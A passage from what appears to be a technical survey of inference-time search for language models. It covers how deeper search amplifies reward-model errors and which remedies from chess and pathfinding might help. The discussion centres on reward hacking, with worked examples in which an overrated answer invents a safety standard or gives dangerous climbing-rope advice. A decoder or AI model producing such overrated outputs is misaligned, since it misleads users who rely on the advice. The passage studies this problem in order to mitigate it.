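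| Blockwise controlled decoding | Number of pruning rounds, with blocks compared with whole responses | None beyond the block | KL divergence from the base model |
| Beam search with a DPO model | Number of beams | None | GPT-4 win rate and length |
| TREASURE | Texts kept per step and options per text | Always one filled-in text | Diversity |

Liu and Cohen's program applies value-guided MCTS, which looks ahead, to preference rewards. But extra trials both add leaves and extend the most promising branches, so comparing few trials with many changes the search's width and depth together.

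Most direct tests of depth, such as those by Snell and colleagues and Li and colleagues, use tasks with checkable answers. Little or no evidence isolates the effect of depth on helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Joo and Klabjan describe a similar gap in the theory of over-optimisation, which mostly covers choices among finished responses. They suggest that over-optimisation may be worse in step-by-step search, because the evaluator's errors also determine which partial texts receive more computation.

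The available results support the narrower conclusion that, with preference rewards, a wider search can lower true reward, sometimes with a recognisable bias in the output, such as excessive length. Looking further ahead would make this worse if the feature that the reward overrates appears late in a response, as the invented safety standard does on the rope tree. On the other hand, lookahead could reveal that an opening that sounds helpful usually leads to dangerous advice.

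### An experiment that isolates depth

A suitable experiment would vary only how much of the text the evaluator scores. At each step, the base model writes N candidate sentences and finishes the response once from each. The evaluator scores each text only up to k sentences past the candidate. At k = 0, it scores the text through the end of the candidate, and at the largest k it scores the whole response. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score, discards all the continuations, and repeats this for the next sentence.

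Every version scores N leaves per choice and, for responses of equal length, makes the same number of choices and generates the same amount of text. The number of choices is equal because the program discards the winning continuation. If it kept the continuation, the deepest version would be best-of-N and choose only once, while the shallowest would choose at every sentence.

The researchers would score the finished responses with the proxy and with a held-out reward model trained on comparisons by different people. Human judges would rate a sample, in case the two models share a bias. Fixing the number of sentences would prevent longer responses from getting extra choices, and reporting the number of words would show whether the search still favoured longer responses.

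A second run would use the held-out model to guide the search. It would show what lookahead can achieve when the evaluator and the measure of true reward agree, since a single continuation can be too unrepresentative to help even then. Comparing the two runs would distinguish these cases:

| Proxy reward as k grows, guided by the proxy | True reward, guided by the proxy | True reward, guided by the held-out model | Likely explanation |
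|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Lookahead amplifies the proxy's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Lookahead helps despite the proxy's errors |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Single continuations are a poor guide |

The choice of proxy could decide the result. If its scores for partial text are meaningless, the largest k might win for that reason alone. The experiment should therefore include a value function and evaluators of different quality. Accuracy on labelled pairs should not be the only basis for choosing the evaluators, because Liu and colleagues warn that this common measure may not reflect how well a reward model works in best-of-N or search.

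To study full trees, researchers could add a version in which the number of leaves grows with depth. Comparing it with the N-leaf version at the same depth would measure the effect of the extra width.

The experiment would take a manageable amount of computation. If the difference between two depths on the same prompt has a standard deviation equal to that of true reward, detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 3,100 prompts. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 16 candidates and responses of ten sentences, each run generates the equivalent of 88 responses per prompt. Testing five depths would therefore require about 1.4 million responses for each evaluator, compared with the roughly 10 million that each proxy scored in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment.

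## Remedies that change where and how far to search

A decoder can change which texts it scores and how far it extends them without changing its evaluator. Chess programmers developed most of these methods in the 1960s and 1970s because programs that always searched to the same depth sometimes made absurd moves.

### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973) named the cause of these moves the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. It comes from combining an evaluator with a rule for ending the search, since nothing beyond the last move searched affects the score. The simplest example in *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) is a one-ply search that counts pieces. The program takes a rook with its queen because the count then looks equal, although the opponent can capture the queen on the next move.

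Deeper searches make the same mistake further ahead. In another of Berliner's examples, a three-ply search finds that a bishop is trapped. The program advances a pawn that the opponent must answer, which delays the loss of the bishop beyond the search depth, so the bishop looks safe. On the next turn the threat reappears, and the program gives up something else. Berliner saw programs do this five or six times in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives a position in which even an eight-ply search might sacrifice four pawns and treat a doomed queen as saved.

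The horizon can also create imaginary gains. A program that scores a position higher when its knight is on a central square may exchange other pieces first, so that the knight arrives on the last ply searched, just before a pawn can drive it away.

Similarly, a decoder that looks two sentences ahead might prefer a candidate that puts a harmless sentence before dangerous advice, because the advice then comes too late for the evaluator to score it. The repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues found in their search results would fit this pattern, but an evaluator that overrates repetition would produce them too. Delay is also less futile in text than in chess, because a chess opponent will carry out a threat but the base model may never write the dangerous sentence.

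### Quiescence search

Chess programs reduce the horizon effect with quiescence search. They score only quiet positions, where no capture or other forcing move is about to change the balance. If the search ends in an unstable position, the program keeps searching forcing moves only, until it reaches a quiet position. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs usually detect instability from differences in the evaluator's scores between positions.

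A decoder can apply the same rule to text by extending a candidate whenever its last sentence changed its score sharply. Suppose the decoder is choosing between two new answers about the old climbing rope, and the evaluator's scores are reasonable for each text as it stands.

| Sentence | Opening C | Score so far | Opening D | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You can check the rope yourself." | 7 | "I can't tell from here if it's safe." | 4 |
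| 2 | "Run it through your hands and feel for stiff or flat spots." | 7.5 | "Ropes can weaken without visible damage." | 6.5 |
| 3 | "If you find none, it's safe to climb on." | 2 | "If you don't know its history, don't climb on it." | 8 |

The decoder ranks C highest after one sentence and still ranks it highest after two. Only the finished answers show that C is dangerous. A rule that extends any text whose last sentence changed the score by more than 1 point leaves C at 7.5, because C's second sentence added only half a point. The rule extends D, which reaches 8 and wins. This choice is right, but the problem with C goes undetected, and C would have won if D had finished at 7.

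This example shows the analogy's main weakness. A threatened queen is already on the board and the program can list the captures that matter, but a dangerous sentence doesn't exist until the model writes it, and it can follow several calm ones. Captures also run out, whereas text has no small set of forcing continuations. Marsland wrote that the best form of quiescence search was unclear even in chess, and *Learning to Play* still describes it as needing a lot of experimentation.

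Noise in the evaluator also causes false alarms. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two successive scores will differ by more than 1 point 48% of the time even when quality hasn't changed. Extending only some candidates creates another problem, because the decoder must then compare texts of different lengths.

The decoder can save computation by extending only the leading candidate. According to Berliner, the chess programmer Richard Greenblatt had his program search two plies further along any new best line before accepting it. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two. In the rope example, finishing only C would reveal the fall from 7.5 to 2. The decoder would then have to finish D as well, since D would be the new leader and its ending would still be untested.

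### Scoring at natural boundaries

A decoder can avoid some unstable scores by scoring only after a sentence, a reasoning step or the whole response is complete. Waiting for the whole response is the most thorough option but takes the most computation.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which uses entropy to find boundaries between units of meaning. Entropy is high when the base model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It tends to be low within a unit and higher at the start of the next one, so CARDS ends a segment when the entropy of the next token passes a threshold, or after about 32 tokens. It then scores the text so far and either keeps the new segment or samples another.

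They tested the boundaries on pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model identified the preferred response nearly as accurately from partial responses cut at these boundaries as from complete ones. Its partial scores also correlated more strongly with its final scores than when segments had a fixed length. This is encouraging, because Rashid and colleagues had proved that such a model could in principle give unfinished text any score. However, the correlation compares the reward model with itself, so a mistake that appears in both scores would strengthen the correlation.

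CARDS was also faster than best-of-20. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 76 minutes to produce 100 responses, while best-of-20 took 235 minutes. GPT-4 rated the CARDS responses higher on average, at 6.28 compared with 5.80.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that longer partial texts tend to get higher rewards, so CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the response grows. A decoder that extends only its unstable candidates would need a similar adjustment, or the longer texts would have an unfair advantage. A text can also reach a natural boundary in meaning before the advice is complete, as it does after each of the first two sentences of C.

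### Lookahead at uncertain tokens

Another approach uses ordinary decoding for most of the text and looks ahead only at difficult choices. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming problems in *AdaDec*. They first located the token where each of 46 incorrect model-written programs departed from a correct solution. The median entropy was 1.26 at these tokens and 0.03 elsewhere.

AdaDec pauses when entropy passes a threshold learned separately for each base model. It takes the three most probable tokens, extends each by up to five more tokens, and keeps the one whose continuation has the highest average log-probability. Across nine models and three sets of problems, it paused on 6.75% of tokens on average. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding.

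| Problem set | Accuracy, beam search | Accuracy, AdaDec | Time per problem, beam search | Time per problem, AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +3.1 points | +3.6 points | +7.4 s | +0.8 s |
| MBPP+ | +4.0 points | +7.6 points | +2.1 s | +0.3 s |
| DevEval | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +24.6 s | +7.5 s |

AdaDec beat beam search in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and problem set and lost in seven. Lookahead did worse in the mathematics experiments that gave every method the same computation, but AdaDec's lookahead did better in less time. This suggests that lookahead is more worthwhile when a decoder uses it only for the few tokens that need it.

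He and colleagues also varied the lookahead from two to nine tokens, using one small model and 164 problems. The model solved the most problems, 107, with a lookahead of five tokens. It solved 104 to 106 with longer lookaheads and 102 with greedy decoding. They attribute the decline after five tokens to uncertainty building up over longer continuations, but a difference of one to three problems is too small to show that longer lookahead did harm.

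AdaDec has no reward model, so these results don't show whether selective lookahead reduces reward hacking. Entropy measures the base model's uncertainty, while quiescence search looks for positions where the evaluator is unreliable. A model can generate an invented safety standard with very low entropy, so the decoder wouldn't pause to look ahead.

### Iterative deepening and stopping rules

Chess programs rarely fix their search depth in advance. With iterative deepening, a program searches one ply ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. The repetition adds little work, because each level of a tree is much larger than the one before. With 35 moves per position, a typical figure for chess, the shallower searches together add about 3% to the number of leaves in a full tree. Marsland reports that programs often save time overall, since they store the best moves from each search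 and try them first in the next.

A decoder could extend the same continuation of each candidate one sentence at a time and score it after every sentence. This would generate no more text than going straight to the greatest depth, but it would require more evaluator scores. Chess programs stop searching mainly when time runs out, whereas a decoder that may get worse with depth requires another stopping rule.

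One possible rule is to stop when two successive depths give the same choice. On the original rope tree with maximum backup, the decoder chooses A both with no lookahead and with one sentence of lookahead, so it stops before the next level, where the false score of 9 for B2y would have changed its choice to B. The rule avoids this error only by luck, because if the 9 were accurate, the decoder would stop at the same point and miss the best response.

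*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) proposes using a rule from probability theory to end the lookahead when further search offers no expected improvement. *φ-Decoding* also limits the number of continuations and their depth. Removing these limits made the method use more computation and lowered its accuracy, apparently because poor continuations interfered with its choices. In the tests reported in *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, *φ-Decoding* averaged 59.5% on six reasoning benchmarks with one model, compared with 57.0% for an earlier lookahead method, Predictive Decoding, and used 7% less computation. With another model, it scored 47.6% against 43.1% and used 25% less computation. *φ-Decoding* and Predictive Decoding differ in other ways, so early stopping may explain only part of the gain.

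Stopping only when the highest score stops rising would be a poor rule for a maximising search, because maximisation bias alone would keep raising that score as the number of leaves grows. A rule based on the search's choice, or on an average score over a fixed number of continuations, avoids this problem.

### Choosing the depth for each case

In pathfinding, choosing the best depth separately for each problem gave much shorter routes than any fixed depth. Luštrek and Bulitko went further on one map with a single goal:

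| How the agent chose its depth | Average path length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Best single depth for the whole map (depth 1) | 253 | 8 |
| Best depth for each starting square | 132 | 59 |
| Best depth for each square it reached | 113 | 34 |

Changing depth along the way shortened the paths and reduced the search. But the researchers chose the depths in hindsight, after trying all ten from every square. The map had 8,743 squares, or about 76 million pairs of start and goal, so doing this for every pair would take a great deal of computation. When they grouped the squares into 58 regions and stored one depth for each, the average path was 169, still a third shorter than with the best single depth.

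A decoder almost never encounters the same partial text twice, so it can't look up a stored depth. It would have to predict the right depth from something it can measure, such as entropy or the difficulty of the prompt. The program by He and colleagues adapts where it looks ahead, but its maximum lookahead is fixed, and they leave adaptive depth to future work.

Sometimes it is best not to search. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey advises against extensive search on easy or short problems, where it brings little benefit, and when scoring uses up so much of the budget that little is left for exploring. The survey also reports that search usually brings only marginal gains in open-ended writing without checkable answers. In the checkers experiment in *LEAD*, planning ahead helped with hard moves but introduced mistakes on easy ones, which is another reason to vary depth with difficulty.

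### Searching again after every step

In Luštrek and Bulitko's earlier study of pathfinding, searching again after every move cut the share of pathological problems from 57.7% to 13.1%. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes a similar method for decoding that looks ahead again at each step before picking the next action.

The benefit of searching again depends on whether the new search reaches further into the text. If a decoder looks three sentences ahead and keeps one, the next search covers one more sentence. If it already finishes every candidate, the next search reaches no further. It only draws a different random sample of endings, and it may discard a good response that the decoder has already found. Keeping that response as one of the candidates would prevent this loss, but the same method would also preserve an overrated response.

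Searching again also takes a lot of computation. For a ten-sentence response with four candidates, finishing every candidate at every sentence requires generating 220 sentences. Searching only at the first and sixth sentences requires 60, and best-of-four requires 40. Searching at every sentence also involves ten pruning rounds, each of which can permanently discard a good text, so frequent searches are riskier when the evaluator is unreliable.

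### Signs that a search is too deep

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, by Dalal and colleagues, suggests checking the margin between the two highest scores. In its example, a perplexity-guided beam search of width 4 answered 59.7% of biology questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a single sample. The top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search rejected a path to the right answer because its score was 0.009 worse.

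A small margin between the top two scores can mean that the evaluator does not distinguish the candidates well or that they are equally good. Margins also shrink as the pool grows. Among equally good candidates with normally distributed errors, the average margin is 0.73 standard deviations with 4 candidates and 0.48 with 16. Developers should therefore compare margins only between searches with the same number of leaves. A large margin does not prove safety, since B2y outscores the next candidate by 2 points.

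The paper also recommends a pilot run that compares widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems. This would have worked in its own experiments. For all three base models, accuracy at width 2 rose with the process reward model and fell slightly with perplexity. The change at width 4 was in the same direction in every case except one, where accuracy with perplexity was flat. But a pilot can't determine the best width. With Mistral and the process reward model, accuracy rose at width 2, fell by about 3 points at width 3 and then recovered at width 4.

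These tests varied width, but a developer could run the same kind of pilot on depth, keeping the number of candidates fixed. It would need more than 200 prompts to reliably detect an average difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations of true reward. The experiment proposed in the previous section could detect a difference a quarter of that size.

Another warning sign is a proxy reward that rises much faster than a held-out measure. Li, Wang and colleagues report an example with a Mistral model, although they compared methods, not depths. The average score from the reward model that guided decoding was 8.85 for ARGS and 12.49 for CARDS, while GPT-4's average rating was 7.57 for ARGS and 7.65 for CARDS. Both judges in the study still rated CARDS as better or equal in most direct comparisons, so the gap is not evidence of harm, but it shows that little of a large gain in proxy reward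 may carry over to another judge. Li, Wang and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate reward model could leave their method, CARDS, open to reward hacking.

Developers can also track how often the search changes the base model's choice. In the Atari experiments, search did the most harm in the game where it agreed with the original agent least often. In AdaDec's threshold tests, the model solved 107 of 164 problems when the decoder paused at 2.8% of tokens and 104 when it paused at 7.8%, which is a small difference. Any search has to disagree with the base model sometimes to improve on it. Disagreement is a warning sign when it keeps growing with depth and the held-out measure stops improving.

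### Errors in finished text

None of these methods can correct an evaluator that is confidently wrong about a finished response. On the original rope tree, the score jumps from 5 to 9 when the last sentence of B2y adds the invented safety standard. A chess program would search further after such a jump, but here the response has already ended. Searching again from the start could find B2y again, and the evaluator would still give it a 9.

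A search that stops earlier avoids B2y only because it never reaches it. Quiescence search relies on the evaluator being accurate once a position is quiet, but a reward model can still score finished advice wrongly.

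## Remedies that change how scores are used

A decoder can also keep the same search and evaluator but use the scores differently. Maximum backup makes no allowance for error in the scores, so a single overrated ending can decide the choice. Most alternatives reduce the influence of scores that look unreliable, but they differ in how they identify those scores.

### Scores as probabilities

Judea Pearl suggested treating each score as the probability that a position is won. A player to move loses only if every move fails. If the moves' chances of winning are p₁, p₂ and so on, and these are independent, the position's chance is

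1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

When the opponent moves, the player must be winning after every reply, so the product rule multiplies the probabilities of winning after each reply (p₁ × p₂ × …). It uses all the scores, whereas minimax passes only the highest or lowest score up the tree.

In *Comparing Minimax and Product in a Variety of Games*, Chi and Nau expected the product rule to do best with weak evaluators. They measured weakness by how often an evaluator preferred a lost position to a won one, using random pairs of positions at the same depth. In a small version of kalah, the product rule won 63.4% of games against minimax when this error rate was 13.5%, but only 51.2% when it was 7.7%. In Othello experiments they cite, minimax did better than the product rule 82.8% of the time with a strong evaluator and 63.1% with a weak one. The product rule also takes more computation. Minimax programs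 use alpha-beta pruning to skip moves that cannot change the result, and no correct method can skip as many under the product rule.

Without an opponent, only the first formula applies. It gives the chance that at least one ending is good, which is useful in a game because the player will search again before choosing among the later moves. A decoder that has already scored finished responses gets no new information about them. If an opening has 64 endings that each have a 5% chance of being good, the formula scores the opening at 96%, but whichever ending the decoder returns still has a 5% chance. The formula would rank this opening above one with a single ending that has a 90% chance.

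The product rule makes a single high score less decisive. Dividing the scores on the original rope tree by ten and treating them as probabilities gives opening A 97.6% and opening B 96.6%, so the decoder chooses A despite the false score of 9 for B2y. But it would have chosen B if B2y had scored 9.3.

### Error-minimizing minimax

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) uses minimax to label positions as won or lost and estimates the chance that each label is wrong. When the evaluator's direct label for a position is more reliable than the label from deeper search, it uses the direct label.

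In their example, the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. One move looks winning because both of the opponent's replies look good for the player. That label is wrong if the evaluator misjudged either reply, a 19% chance. The direct label is also "won" but has only a 10% chance of error, so the program uses that figure instead. The other move looks losing, with a 9% chance of error. The position therefore looks won, and this is wrong only if the first label is wrong and the second is right, which happens 10% × 91% = 9.1% of the time. If the program had kept the 19% figure, the position's chance of error would be 17.3%.

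Wilson and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 10,000 of Pearl's board-splitting games. With an artificial evaluator that was wrong 10% of the time, it was the only one of three methods that did not get worse as search deepened. With the evaluator that counts winning squares, the product rule did slightly better. Zuckerman and colleagues later found a version of kalah in which error-minimizing minimax beat ordinary minimax at every depth. The method assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, but Wilson and colleagues concede that an evaluator that is wrong about one position will often be wrong about the positions that follow it. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's error rate, and it cannot use alpha-beta pruning.

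The method loses most of its value without an opponent. In the example, the substitution lowered the estimated chance of error at a level where the opponent moves. In decoding with pass/fail scores, the search labels an opening good if at least one ending passes. When only one passes, the program estimates the chance of error as the chance that the pass is wrong and all the fails are right. With one pass among four endings and a 5% error rate, this is 0.05 × 0.95³, or 4.3%. A direct label has a 5% chance of error, so the program keeps the search's label even if the pass is false. It can switch to the direct label only when every ending fails, which prevents some underrating but no overrating.

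### The Bellman correction

The correction by Hallak and colleagues was designed for decisions without an opponent. It addresses the larger errors on unfamiliar moves that made tree search harmful in Atari games. To estimate those errors, the program compares the value function's direct estimate for each move with its estimate after searching one move ahead. The difference is the Bellman error. Let δₒ be this error for the move the original agent prefers and δₑ its average for the other moves. With A moves per position and a search of depth d, the program subtracts the following from the value of every move except the preferred one:

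γ^d × [√(ln A) × (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8]

Here γ is the discount factor. With four moves, depth 2, no discounting (γ = 1), δₒ = 1 and δₑ = 2, the penalty is 1.8 points. An unfamiliar move must score more than 1.8 points higher than the preferred move to replace it.

With this correction, scores rose with depth in every game tested. At depth 4 they were often more than double the original agent's score, and in BeamRider about five times as high. In Asteroids, search without the correction did just as well. The correction adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the search already produces. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by a constant they chose by trying several values, so the formula alone does not account for the gains.

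A decoder could treat the base model's most probable step as the preferred move. It could also estimate something like the Bellman error by comparing a partial text's score with the average score of several sampled continuations. An exact value function gives a partial text the average value of its possible continuations, so a large gap would suggest that the value function is unreliable there. But if the value function overrates flattery by 2 points both before and after each step, the two errors would cancel and the comparison would show no gap.

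Hallak and colleagues suggest other measures of uncertainty, and researchers have since tried some of them on language models. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) score each reasoning step several times with random parts of the process reward model switched off, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses an ensemble to estimate a range of values for each partial solution, then draws at random from these ranges to decide which partial solutions to keep.

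Random draws give uncertain candidates a chance of surviving, whereas the Bellman correction penalises them. Giving them a chance can make sense when a search keeps many partial solutions, because one doubtful candidate does little harm and may turn out well. Penalising them can make sense when a decoder returns only one response, because that response could be an overrated candidate.

### Average backup

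Averaging reduces errors that differ from one ending to the next. B2y on the rope tree is overrated by 8 points. An error of that size in one of sixteen endings raises their average by half a point, but it can raise their maximum by the full 8.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue that MCTS has an advantage over minimax when the evaluator is learned. MCTS averages over a large subtree, which tends to cancel errors, while minimax carries the largest errors to the root. AlphaZero, which uses MCTS, won 28 games and drew 72 against the 2016 version of Stockfish. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and gained more than Stockfish did from extra thinking time.

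This comparison does not isolate the effect of the backup rule, because that version of Stockfish had a handwritten evaluator and AlphaZero had a neural network. Newer versions of Stockfish combine a neural network with minimax and still improve with more time. *Learning to Play* still rates alpha-beta search above MCTS for chess, checkers and Othello.

The main drawback of averaging is that it can hide a rare good continuation. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) notes that the average can mislead when only one line of play wins. Averaging also does not fully prevent pathology, since Nguyen and Ramanujan found that MCTS too can make worse choices with more search.

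Average backup also gives no protection at the last step. If a decoder has reached B2 and must choose between B2x and B2y, each finished response has only its own score, so there is nothing to average. In mathematics, a program can combine responses that reach the same answer. Li and colleagues' CRISP method adds up the normalised scores of all solutions with the same final answer. A wrong answer that appears once with a score of 0.9 then loses to a right one that appears five times with a score of 0.6 each time. This fits their finding that the highest-scoring wrong answers were usually rare.

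With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model and the same process reward model, CRISP solved 76% of MATH problems and beam search solved 73%. CRISP also reuses the opening steps of high-scoring solutions, so the summed scores may explain only part of the gain. The method would be hard to apply to advice about a climbing rope, because such advice rarely reduces to a single answer that a program can match.

### Base-model probabilities in MCTS

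Many versions of MCTS, including the one described earlier, give each option a bonus in proportion to its probability under the base model, and the constant c sets the size of that bonus. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the resulting shares of visits approximately maximise

average value − λ × KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the visit shares

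where λ = c√N / (A + N) for N trials and A options. The search therefore penalises departures from the base model, but the penalty gets weaker as the search gets longer.

Consider two options whose values stay fixed during the search. The base model gives the first a probability of 99%, and the evaluator scores it 0.5. The second has a probability of 1% and a false score of 0.9. With c = 2, the formula gives:

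| Trials | Strength of the penalty (λ) | Share of visits to the overrated option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 95% |

The base model has the least influence in long searches, which are also the most likely to find an overrated option. Developers could keep that influence from shrinking by increasing c in proportion to the square root of the number of trials, which keeps λ roughly constant. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) adjusts c for a fixed amount of search to control how closely a game program follows a model of human play. The program reproduces that model's choices when c is very large and picks the move with the highest value when c is near zero.

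### Penalties for departing from the base model

Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models on a learned reward. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the penalty's strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most popular way to limit over-optimisation in such training as of 2026. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training programs often estimate the penalty for each token as β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the new and original models.

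Decoding can apply the penalty without training. *EXACT* (2026) derives the best distribution under this objective, in which each response has a probability proportional to

base model's probability × e^(reward/β)

A decoder can approximate this by sampling responses from the base model and picking one at random with weights e^(reward/β). For token-by-token guidance, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting only to the base model's k most probable tokens, because scoring the whole vocabulary would take too much computation. Tokens outside the top k therefore can't be chosen, whatever their score.

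The penalty works best when the base model rarely writes text that the evaluator overrates, and it does little to prevent such text when the model writes it often. It also makes good responses harder to choose if they are rare under the base model. When a decoder ranks responses by reward + β × ln(base probability), a response that is ten times less likely than another needs a reward about 2.3β points higher to outrank it. This ranking also favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the log-probability.

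### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic decoder lowers the scores of responses that the evaluator is likely to misjudge. This can be more selective than penalising everything the base model rarely writes. In the 8-puzzle experiments, pessimistic heuristics caused less pathology than optimistic ones, which gives some support for this approach.

*From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual responses, so the program penalizes them by subtracting a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. Calculating the penalty takes about the same order of computation as scoring the response. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the program chose from 512 responses by Llama-3.2-3B. The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems.

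| Problem set | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Smallest penalty, ignoring reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage from a large pool on all three sets. But on two of them, the program did better when it ignored the reward and picked the most typical response. On GSM8K, the third set, using the reward added less than a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding unusual responses, which may not help when the best response is unusual.

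Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the whole selection process. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the output moves from the base model by using rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each sampled response with a probability that depends on its score. They proved that the method's performance does not decline as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this approach as too conservative because it penalises unusual responses even when the reward model scores them correctly.

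The best method also depends on how researchers define success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge responses by how often they win comparisons with other responses, rather than by their average true reward. They propose a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids reward hacking by this measure, and prove that earlier approaches fall short of the best possible result.

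### Keeping dissimilar candidates

Beam search can fill up with variations on one overrated idea. Joo and Klabjan address this with a maximin rule, which chooses the set of candidates with the best guaranteed total under a limit on the evaluator's errors. Their program keeps the m partial solutions that maximise

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity, which the program measures from the process reward model's internal representations, is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for unrelated ones. B reflects how large the errors could be.

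For example, suppose a search has to keep two of three candidates, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to either. With B = 0.3, the first two have a guaranteed total of 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.8, or 1.20. Replacing the second candidate with the third raises the total to 1.70 − 0.3 × √2, or 1.28, so the program keeps the less similar pair. If B is below about 0.15, it keeps the two candidates with the highest scores.

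Joo and Klabjan compared this rule with ordinary beam search using the same process reward model. With Phi-3.5-mini as the base model and a budget of 64 partial solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 70.2%, which is 19 more problems solved out of 500. With a budget of 16, it rose only from 63.2% to 63.8%. The maximin rule was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. At the smaller budget, it added 0.27% to the running time. They report average relative improvements of 17% to 35% over beam search, but much of that increase comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, where solving a few more problems makes a large relative difference.

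They also added random noise to the process reward model's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its original accuracy and maximin lost 1.4%. The test used 100 problems, so ordinary search lost roughly nine problems and maximin lost one. The noise was independent for each score, so the test does not show how well maximin handles errors that similar solutions share, which it was designed to address.

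Keeping dissimilar candidates makes it less likely that one pruning mistake removes every viable solution, and such mistakes can add up over a long response. But the rule has no effect when the program keeps only one candidate, because every option then gets the same penalty, B, and the program picks the option with the highest score. The rule therefore does not change greedy guidance or the final choice of a response.

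### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. The decoder can use the average score or, more pessimistically, the lowest. Either choice can prevent a response from being selected just because one model scores it too high, but every extra model adds computation.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking both in training and in the selection of finished responses. Ensembles worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors.

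Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly similar errors limit the benefit. If each of J models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average score's error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.77, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.72. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training, where adding more reward models that share a bias produces a language model that fits the biased average reward.

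The next example compares three ways of choosing among four answers about the old climbing rope. The last column penalizes departures from the base model, with β = 1, by adding the natural logarithm of the base probability to Model 1's score.

| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Base probability | Model 1 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: advises against using a rope with an unknown history | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5% | 4.0 |
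| Vague: says it depends on age and wear | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 40% | 5.1 |
| Repetitive: reassures the user five times | 2 | 9.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| Invented: cites a safety standard that doesn't exist | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 1% | 4.4 |

The three methods rank the answers as follows:

| Method | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Model 1's score | Repetitive, Invented, Careful, Vague |
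| Lowest score in the ensemble | Invented, Careful, Vague, Repetitive |
| Model 1 with the penalty | Vague, Invented, Careful, Repetitive |

The ensemble removes the error that only Model 1 makes, but all three models score the invented standard as if it were real, so that answer wins. Its true reward is even lower than the repetitive answer's. Averaging the scores would produce the same winner. Penalising disagreement would not help either, since the models' scores for this answer differ by only half a point.

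At β = 1, the penalty keeps both overrated answers from winning, but the vague answer wins instead of the careful one. No value of β makes the careful answer win. The repetitive answer wins when β is below about 0.22, the invented one wins between 0.22 and 0.81, and the vague one wins above that. The penalty also works against the invented answer only because the base model rarely writes it. If the base model wrote it 20% of the time, its penalised score at β = 1 would be 7.4 and it would win.

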